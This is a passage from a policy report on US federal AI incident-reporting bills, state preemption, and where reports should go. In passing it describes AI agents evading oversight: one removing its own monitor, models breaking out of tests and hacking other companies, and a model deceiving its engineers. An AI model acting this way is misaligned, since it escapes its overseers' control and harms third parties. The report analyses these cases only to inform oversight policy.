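Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, argued that the duty to supply information, backed by fines, would amount to regulation even though the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers. It also objected that the bill provides no new money. The second objection matters more for incident reporting, because an office without extra staff would struggle to both test models and handle emergencies. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced,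 and no later action is known.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which deals only with reporting. It would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. In his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Moran argued that the United States has no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

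A developer would have to report an incident within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had happened. Commerce would require faster reports when a danger was imminent or continuing. According to a summary by PRIA, a service that analyzes bills, each report would cover the likely attackers or methods, the safeguards that failed and the steps the developer had taken. The developer would also have to send follow-up reports. California's form requires neither these details nor follow-up reports.

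The bill also covers behavior that falls short of a catastrophe, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, according to a PYMNTS article based on a Reuters story. OpenAI would probably have had to report the agent that removed its own monitor on October 6. If the company had noticed the removal that day, its report would have been due on October 13, a week before it told the public.

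Commerce would decide which models the law covers by setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This is more flexible than a threshold based on the computing power used in training, because it can also cover smaller models that are dangerous. It is also slower to start, because developers would presumably not have to file reports until Commerce had designated some models.

Commerce would have to tell certain congressional leaders about an imminent risk within 48 hours. Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism, but its warning to Congress would still have to reach an agency able to respond. The bill had no cosponsors when it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

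### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger proposal. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, compared the draft's incident reporting rules to those of California and New York. The draft would have sent reports to CAISI, written CAISI into law, moved it out of NIST and given it $100 million a year.

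Seven weeks later, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier AI provisions as a separate bill. They kept the basic system but shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

#### What developers would report

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control of the model would count. The other two categories would stay essentially the same.

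This would close the gap in the hypothetical case of the stolen weights, because the company would have to report the theft by Thursday morning even though nobody had been hurt and the thief was unknown.

The change would probably also cover the attack on Hugging Face and the breach of the Australian Medicare website. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, so a report would have been due by August 15, almost four weeks before the company told the Australian government. But the report would have gone to Commerce, and the bill's reporting section would not require Commerce to tell that government.

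The July text does not define "loss of control". An agent that breaks into another company seems clearly to qualify, but one that ignores the first instruction to stop and obeys the second may not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar objection to an OpenAI proposal. It argued that "critical safety incident" had no settled meaning, and that the government was still working out what companies must report under CIRCIA four years after that law passed. The FRONTIER Act partly answers this objection by listing four categories, but it leaves the meaning of the broadest one to be argued over when an incident happens.

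#### Who would receive the reports

The reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the under secretary would have to set up a confidential way for developers and the public to report incidents. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review those from the public. Cal OES has a similar duty to collect reports, but the under secretary could also write rules requiring more information in them.

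The rule for emergencies has a serious problem. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction", which, as in California, might be a local police department. The 72-hour duty to report to Commerce applies "except as provided" in the emergency rule, so a developer could argue that it need not report such incidents to Commerce at all.

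According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's activities when there was an imminent catastrophic risk. However, the bill could send the most urgent reports to the police but not to Commerce. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to notify both within 24 hours.

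The emergency power is also much narrower than the duty to report, because it requires a catastrophic risk, with the same high thresholds as California's law. Commerce would hear about an agent that had broken into one small company, but it might not be able to order the developer to stop using that agent.

#### Penalties, secrecy and the states

A developer that broke the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a report 30 days late could cost about $30 million. The penalty would also apply to smaller frontier developers, which California exempts from fines. In *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had described the daily penalties in the June draft as a vast expansion of the state limits.

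The under secretary would have to restrict the reports to officials with a specific need to know. But the reporting section does not exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act or stop the government from using a report as evidence against the company that sent it. CIRCIA provides both protections for cyber incident reports.

The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports, and those who did could sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. California's attorney general could then learn of an incident from the federal government, but Cal OES, which runs the state's reporting portal, would have to get the report from the attorney general.

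#### Audits

A reporting duty depends on the developer to find the incident and admit that it qualifies. The FRONTIER Act would add two outside checks. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, which must explain how they identify and respond to incidents. The very largest would also need continuous assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months to the company and the under secretary simultaneously.

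At Anthropic, a model's January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. An outside assessor with access to the test records might have found it sooner, though it would have needed to know what to look for among millions of records.

Industry critics objected to the audits and data sharing in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sharing sensitive records is risky because each assessor becomes another target for spies. The July text lets developers restrict how assessors handle trade secrets, and it limits the heaviest duties to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defended this tiered approach as a way to focus on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,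 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### The proposals since October

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

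That would be a duty to report risks, not incidents. If a model escaped between assessments, the evaluator's deadline would not start until the next assessment ended. The draft would also let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk above roughly the same thresholds as California's law.

Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible policies that it had been recommending since June. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) replied that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic's record of voluntary disclosure gives it some credibility on how reporting should work. But it would have to obey the law it was helping to write, so Congress has reason to treat the draft as an interested party's position.

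Three stronger proposals followed. Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

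The SAFE AI Act would require frontier developers to report incidents. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, so officials might see a problem before the developer had decided whether to report it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other businesses. Maloy, a Utah Republican, emphasized clear rules and outside checks.

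The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) for independent monitors who would work inside AI companies and report risks. Approval before release would do little about an incident like the October monitoring failures, which involved agents working inside OpenAI.

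The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What developers or others would report, and when | Recipient | Recipient's power to act | Penalties, secrecy and states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Act (2024) | Expired | AI incidents and near-misses; voluntary | NIST and CISA | None over developers | Public database |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (2024) | Expired after committee approval | AI security incidents; voluntary | NIST | None over developers | No penalty for silence |
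| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | In a Senate committee | Information on models before deployment; no incident deadline | Energy Department | Tests models | At least $1 million a day |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Discussion draft | Critical safety incidents; 15 days | CAISI | Licenses auditors | Up to $1 million per violation per day; would override some state laws |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | In a House committee | Specified incidents; 7 days, or sooner if urgent | Secretary of Commerce | Can demand faster and further reports | Congressional leaders also receive notice |
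| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | In two House committees; Trahan has published a revision | Critical safety incidents; 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if life is at risk | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary can restrict a developer if catastrophe is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation per day; confidential; state attorneys general can opt in |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Not known to have a sponsor | Evaluators report imminent risks; 72 hours after an assessment | Commerce Department | Can block a model if catastrophe is imminent | Would override some state laws |
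| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Discussion draft | Incident reports from frontier developers | Probably the new Commerce regulator | Can block releases and issue emergency orders | Civil penalties; states can go further |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Just announced in the Senate | Developers seek approval before release | New Commerce regulator | Can refuse approval | States can go further |

### Learning and emergency response

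Some of these proposals would create a database for researchers to study, while others would help officials respond to an incident that is still happening. A good database needs many reports, including near-misses, in a common format. Companies can take a few weeks to file accurate reports, and most readers don't need to know which company was involved. Officials responding to an emergency need a report that names the company immediately, even if some details are wrong, and staff have to be on duty at all hours to read it.

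The 2024 bills were meant to help people learn from reported incidents. Catalogs of software flaws work because thousands of computers can have the same flaw, so once someone has described it, everyone else can look for it and install the fix. An AI database could do the same for a weakness in the software that confines AI agents during tests, though it would have been little use to Hugging Face during the attack.

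The House's AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite gap, because it would let the government respond to an incident, but officials would still need to know that something had gone wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in that attack. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), and the government could order a shutdown or restrictions (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Moran's other bill would provide the warning officials need, so the two would fit together quite well.

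The FRONTIER Act is meant to do both jobs. For emergencies, it includes a short deadline and a power to issue orders. But its reporting section does not require Commerce to answer reports at night, acknowledge them or pass them to the FBI and CISA. After the Hugging Face attack, the FBI could have learned from a 72-hour OpenAI report whose agent was responsible, but only if someone at Commerce had called the FBI.

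The bill does little to spread lessons from incidents. From January 2028, the under secretary would send Congress and the president an annual summary of incidents, with companies' names and sensitive details removed. A developer with the same weakness as the company that reported an incident might wait a year for a summary too vague to help. Requiring prompt technical warnings to other developers would be more useful.

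*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organization GovAI, identifies a further gap in existing rules, which do not require anyone to investigate and do not reliably lead to independent investigations or to safety improvements across the industry. For example, OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but the European rules did not require an outside investigation. The outside study of the attack happened only because OpenAI allowed it.

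An investigator would need access to records and staff, and people may be more candid if their answers cannot be used to punish them. That protection is hard to provide under the FRONTIER Act, because the same reports can support a lawsuit. In aviation, one agency investigates accidents and another enforces the rules, which addresses this problem. None of the main AI proposals is known to separate these roles.

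### CAISI and the defense bills

Members of Congress have also tried to give CAISI a firmer legal basis. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026 would establish the center by law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This would make it harder for a future administration to close CAISI, but would not by itself require the center to accept incident reports. The Great American AI Act included both the legal basis and a reporting mechanism. It would also have ended the center's powers after three years, according to a Roll Call article republished by ArcaMax.

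Congress could also address incident reporting in the annual defense authorization act, because it passes one every year and members often attach unrelated measures. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set security requirements for the AI systems it buys and to study more advanced AI, but it did not assign any agency to receive incident reports from frontier developers in general. The House's proposed renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law, part of the current defense bill, would make voluntary warnings easier but would not require any.

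### Why the bills have not passed

Incident reporting has drawn less opposition than the measures attached to it. The Great American AI Act would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bill's reporting rules closely resembled laws that Democratic governors had already signed.

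The White House was also an obstacle at first. In its March 2026 national policy framework, it opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI, which would have ruled out something like the under secretary's office. IAPP described President Trump's later interest in overseeing AI models as a pivot. But he has so far preferred voluntary agreements and executive action, and the disclosure process that Emil Michael is designing may make a law seem less urgent to some members of Congress.

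Many AI bills have also stalled in the House. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was referred to two committees, and LegiScan records no action since (*US HB9925*, LegiScan, 2026). A tracker from the law firm Steptoe listed only one AI law enacted by this Congress as of August, a measure on nonconsensual sexual images (*Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, Steptoe, 2026).

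The incidents of 2026 made members of Congress more ambitious. Their proposals became stricter during the year, and by December all three leading ones would have left stronger state laws in place. The Hugging Face attack cannot explain the whole FRONTIER Act, however, because Obernolte and Trahan had already drafted most of it when OpenAI disclosed the attack.

They lost some Republican support as a result. Obernolte had not joined Trahan's revised bill by early December, although the two were still talking, and Hashim and colleagues counted the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of the three. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the sponsors get hearings and votes. The bills will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

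Even if Congress passed a bill quickly, it might not produce reports soon. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028.

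## How does the fight over preemption affect a federal channel?

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to preempt state AI laws, including the only US laws known to place a general duty on frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The campaign has not removed any of those duties or produced a federal reporting standard, and no known lawsuit challenges California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Depending on how Congress and the courts settle the dispute, federal officials could start to receive mandatory reports, or developers could no longer have to report to anyone.

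### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that contradicts it. In express preemption, Congress uses a statute to explicitly bar states from regulating a certain subject. Conflict preemption needs no such clause and applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts also occasionally find that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

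Reporting duties seldom conflict. A developer that must report to the federal government within 72 hours and to California within 15 days can do both. If Congress created a federal duty without mentioning the states, California's SB 53 would therefore probably remain in force.

Congress can also displace state law while cutting back its own rules. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, and reduced federal regulation of them, because Congress wanted to rely on competition instead. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) uses that act to show how much further the 2025 proposal for AI went. An equally broad aviation law would have displaced every state rule about airplanes.

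A president cannot preempt state law just by signing an order, but a federal agency can preempt it by regulation, though only on subjects Congress has given the agency power over.

### From the Senate vote to the 2026 election

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills then, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in July that both would require developers to report certain incidents to their state's attorney general. If the ban had become law, California and New York could hardly have enforced the duties they later created.

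House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, through the annual defense authorization act, and gave up in early December. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, describe the order as a response to Congress's failure to attach a ban to must-pass bills.

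The White House followed with a four-page legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The framework left the details to Congress.

In June, the Great American AI Act's proposed three-year block on some state laws met resistance from the right as well as the left. The Washington Examiner reported that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

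The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. If "new" means obligations that states create after the federal law passes, SB 53's present reporting duty would stay in force, but California could not carry out Governor Newsom's November proposal to expand it.

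Trahan's November revision would instead set a federal minimum, preempting only state laws that protect the public less. This "floor preemption" might still override SB 53's reporting duty. The July bill has a 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and would cover thefts of model weights that injure nobody. If the revision keeps those terms, a court could well decide that California's duty is the weaker one. California might then have to strengthen SB 53 to keep receiving reports.

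Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois later passed its own frontier law. The November election made a broad ban on state AI laws less likely. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats, most of whom have opposed displacing state laws without strong federal ones. But they are still five short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need.

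### What the 2025 executive order has produced

The White House's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. A draft that leaked in November had also criticized California's new reporting law. The signed version directs the president's advisers to exclude state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI from any preemption proposal. Incident reporting is not among those exceptions.

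#### The Justice Department's task force

The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's law. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled, so the department has no judgment from that dispute to use against other states. It may have learned, though, that a lawsuit can persuade a legislature to weaken a law.

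The task force could argue that SB 53 regulates commerce beyond California's borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the animals. Filing an incident report is also much less of a burden than rebuilding barns to comply with the pork law.

#### The Commerce Department's review

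The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. The list had to include laws that might force developers to "disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. The Secretary of Commerce could try to put SB 53 and the RAISE Act in that category.

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the department had not released the review, and no later publication is known. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether the administration considers incident reporting onerous.

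States on the list would also lose access to the federal broadband funds left over after they have paid to build their networks. The order told agencies to consider withholding other grants unless a state agreed not to enforce the AI laws in question. If agencies did this to California, they would be using federal grants to discourage mandatory reports, when they could use the same grants to pay a state to forward them.

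#### The Federal Communications Commission's proceeding

One part of the order could lead to a federal channel. It told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. That standard would preempt conflicting state laws.

The FCC chairman has 90 days to start the proceeding, counted from the day Commerce publishes its list. If Commerce had met its deadline, the FCC would have had to begin by June 9. Commerce has not published the list, so the period has not started, and no such proceeding is known. The order does not specify whether the standard would cover incidents or which agency would receive the reports. The FCC could meet the order's terms by requiring companies to publish a document about each model.

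The FCC probably lacks the power to do any of this. Before the order, it had asked in an inquiry about telephone and internet lines whether it should also look at state AI laws. Twenty-three state attorneys general objected that state AI laws on matters such as deepfakes and rent-setting had nothing to do with running telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* quotes their warning that the FCC's theory would make sense only if the agency was "prepared to regulate the entire economy". Frontier developers do not run telephone networks, so the attorneys general have the stronger argument unless Congress gives the FCC new powers.

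The Federal Trade Commission's part of the order has moved further but matters less for incident reporting. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law can override state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. This part of the order concerns states making AI models change truthful answers, and a duty to report an incident does not affect what a model tells its users.

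### The lawsuit that could reach SB 53 indirectly

The most serious legal threat to the reporting laws comes from xAI's lawsuit over a different statute, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company sued in December 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and takes its trade secrets. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) considers the statute modest but the case worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

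A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the court heard the appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28.

The result could depend on how strictly the judges examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California wants the most lenient test, and the trial judge used one in between. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. It also quotes opponents of the suit who expect California to win.

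Incident reports should be easier to defend than training data summaries, because they are confidential and mostly factual, but companies could still challenge them. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report to the state on how they defined categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to give opinions on controversial subjects. On SB 53's form, a company gives the date and a plain description, which are facts, but it also explains why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The company could argue that this explanation forces it to express an opinion about catastrophic risk.

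A recent climate case suggests which AI reporting duties the court might allow. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges treated AI the same way, they might allow a duty to report events inside a company, but would be more likely to block SB 53's requirement for periodic summaries of catastrophic risk.

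If a court ruled that the First Amendment bars California from compelling these reports, the ruling would also apply to a federal reporting duty. Congress could still create its own duty if the court ruled only that California may not regulate interstate commerce in this way.

### California's clause on equivalent federal rules

SB 53 offers a less disruptive way to move from state to federal reporting, because Cal OES can let developers follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's. In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, that standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

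No federal document is known to have this status, and there is not yet a good candidate. CISA's rule under CIRCIA would leave out biological weapons unless a computer attack was also involved. If the FRONTIER Act became law, its reporting duty would probably qualify, because that duty covers everything on California's list and usually sets a shorter deadline.

California, unlike New York, would not require its own copy of a report filed this way. Suppose Cal OES designated the FRONTIER Act, and the San Francisco company whose model had been deceiving its engineers chose to comply by following that act. Commerce would receive the report, but Cal OES might not. Cal OES's annual summary for the Legislature would leave the incident out unless Commerce shared the report.

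The clause has an advantage over preemption because California can reverse a designation made under it. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, so if a later Congress repealed the federal duty, developers would again owe their reports to California. A state that had lost its duty through preemption might have to pass a new law to restore it.

### Four ways the dispute could end

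The table shows who would have to be told about two incidents under each outcome. In the first, the San Francisco company's model deceives its engineers in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. In the second, a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt. The federal columns assume that Congress adopts the FRONTIER Act's July definition.

| Outcome | Deceptive model: states | Deceptive model: federal government | Stolen weights: states | Stolen weights: federal government |
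|---|---|---|---|---|
| State duties survive alone | Yes | Only by forwarding or voluntary notice | No | Only by voluntary notice |
| Congress adds a federal duty | Yes | Yes | Only if federal officials share the report | Yes |
| A federal duty replaces the state duties | Only if federal officials share the report | Yes | Only if federal officials share the report | Yes |
| State duties disappear with nothing in their place | No | Only by voluntary notice | No | Only by voluntary notice |

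#### State duties survive alone

This will remain the case unless Congress or a court acts. New York's reporting duty starts in January, but federal officials would still learn of the deceptive model only if a state forwarded the report or the company told them directly.

#### Congress adds a federal duty

Federal officials would get their own report instead of depending on a state to forward one. They might also learn from comparing the reports. A company's account three days after an incident could differ a lot from the one it sends California on day 15, and investigators could ask about the differences.

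This would make the company duplicate work during an emergency. Officials could reduce the duplication by agreeing on one form and a shared deadline, or Cal OES could use its equivalence clause.

#### A federal duty replaces the state duties

A company would send one report to one federal office, and the federal law would determine whether the states heard about the incident. Under the FRONTIER Act's opt-in for state attorneys general, California could recover part of what it lost. Similarly, companies already report major telephone outages to the FCC in confidence, and since 2022 state agencies have been able to apply for access to those reports.

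Reporting would then depend on how good the federal rule is. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the reporting terms of the Great American AI Act closely followed the state laws. A federal copy of SB 53 that also displaced state law would have left the theft unreported everywhere and stopped any state from closing the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the related criticism that SB 53 is hard to keep up to date. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to set and revise binding standards.

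The timing of preemption could also create a gap in reporting. The FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary 180 days to set up a way to receive reports. If a law displaced the state duties as soon as the president signed it, developers might have no working office to report to for six months. Congress could prevent this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal office opened.

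#### State duties disappear with nothing in their place

The 2025 ban would have had this effect, and a broad First Amendment ruling still could. The company with the deceptive model could then fix the problem, or not, without telling any government.

Some information would still reach the federal government. Victims could call the FBI, as Hugging Face did, and developers could volunteer what they knew, as Anthropic and OpenAI did about encryption. Narrow reporting duties, such as those in defense contracts, would remain. But an incident inside a company has no outside victim to report it, and employees who wanted to warn the FBI might no longer have SB 53's protection against retaliation.

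State attorneys general would keep some power even then, because most preemption proposals leave general laws against deception and unsafe business practices alone. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 15, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). General laws let him sue over incidents he already knew about, but they would not require companies to report new ones to him.

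### The case for one rule and the case for keeping the states

Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued the industry's case at a Washington conference on December 1. He warned that states could define AI products differently and that the cost of complying with all the definitions falls hardest on small firms, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He wants a consistent standard that companies can follow in all 50 states.

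The small-business argument is weak for incident reports because very few companies train models large enough to fall under these laws. The burden of duplicate reports is also modest while California and New York use the same definition and nearly the same form. The burden would grow if New York's office wrote its own rules, or if ten more states passed laws with different deadlines.

Security provides better reasons to want a single federal rule. Each extra copy of a report about a model's weaknesses gives spies another chance to steal it, and a state emergency office cannot search foreign intelligence to find out who took a model's weights. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who spoke on the same panel, is a leading defender of state laws, but even he accepts part of this argument. He thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines,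 while states keep their powers over matters such as children's safety and fraud.

The case for the states rests mainly on what Congress has done so far. State laws provide the only general mandatory reports, and every federal alternative is still a proposal. The one federal reporting duty, under Executive Order 14110, ended the day President Trump took office, whereas no president can revoke SB 53. States can also respond to new kinds of failure faster than Congress can. Fiefia objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

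EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve any real contradictions between state and federal law. The American Enterprise Institute, which usually favors light regulation, also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start.

Most people in the preemption debate would accept a federal reporting duty. They disagree about whether and when states should give up their own reporting rules in exchange. A single federal rule would be a reasonable trade if a federal office were already receiving reports at least as good as California's. Until then, preemption would remove an existing source of warnings in return for one that Congress might never create.

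### Does the dispute make cooperation harder?

There is good evidence that the dispute has slowed the spread of reporting laws. Fiefia's own bill would have required AI companies in Utah to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 after the White House called it unfixable, though he plans to bring it back. Axios describes White House calls to other state legislators about their AI bills. Each time a bill fails this way, one fewer state has incident reports it could forward to a federal recipient.

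There is much less evidence that the preemption fight has harmed the sharing of reports. There is no known case of Cal OES withholding an AI report from a federal agency because of the fight, or of a federal agency refusing one. The lack of a published agreement between either state and a federal agency has simpler explanations. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and Cal OES may not have received a qualifying report. CISA, an obvious partner, has also lost staff and money, and WilmerHale expects the new Congress to investigate those losses.

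The dispute could still discourage cooperation. Lawyers at Cal OES might worry that the Justice Department would use a forwarded report to argue that SB 53 collects trade secrets or duplicates federal work. Federal officials might hesitate to build a procedure around a state law that their administration could soon try to overturn. Both concerns are conjecture, and state and federal investigators often work together on crimes while their governments fight in court over something else.

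The administration's position has also become less consistent. In December 2025 it ordered a review of state laws that compel AI companies to report information, and in October 2026 it told the same companies that reporting incidents to the White House was "not optional". If officials now want the information, state reports would be an easy way to get some of it. They could ask Cal OES to agree to share its reports without giving up their argument that Congress should eventually replace SB 53.

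## Which federal body should receive the reports, if any?

No existing federal agency has everything needed to handle frontier AI incident reports. CAISI's staff understand the models but cannot order a company to do anything. The FBI can investigate crimes, but a company whose own model caused the harm may be afraid to call it. CISA takes calls at any hour but knows more about hackers than about deceptive models. Researchers have proposed designs ranging from one powerful agency to purely voluntary contact. The strongest argument is for a single desk that must alert every agency able to help, with a separate channel where companies can report near-misses without being punished.

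### Four ways to organize the reports

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, anyone designing a reporting system has to decide which events it covers, what the reports contain, who sends them and who receives them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found little guidance on how to set up the institutions, so they looked at nine other industries, including aviation, nuclear power and rail.

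#### One federal desk

Under this design, a developer would send every report to one office, which would alert the agencies that could help. The National Response Center, which takes calls about chemical spills, already works this way, so callers do not need to know which agency is responsible. As Wei and Heim describe, it passes reports of environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of train accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration.

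In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes giving the receiving agency much more power. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and make every relevant developer fix the same weakness.

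Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would miss the San Francisco company's deceptive model, which runs only inside the firm. Ortega notes, however, that developers could write national security cases for internal models too.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a milder version, a voluntary national reporting hub that NIST would probably run. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supports the idea as a way for the government to collect better data and set standards where needed. Because reporting would be voluntary, a company could stay silent even in an emergency.

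#### Direct reports to the agency with power

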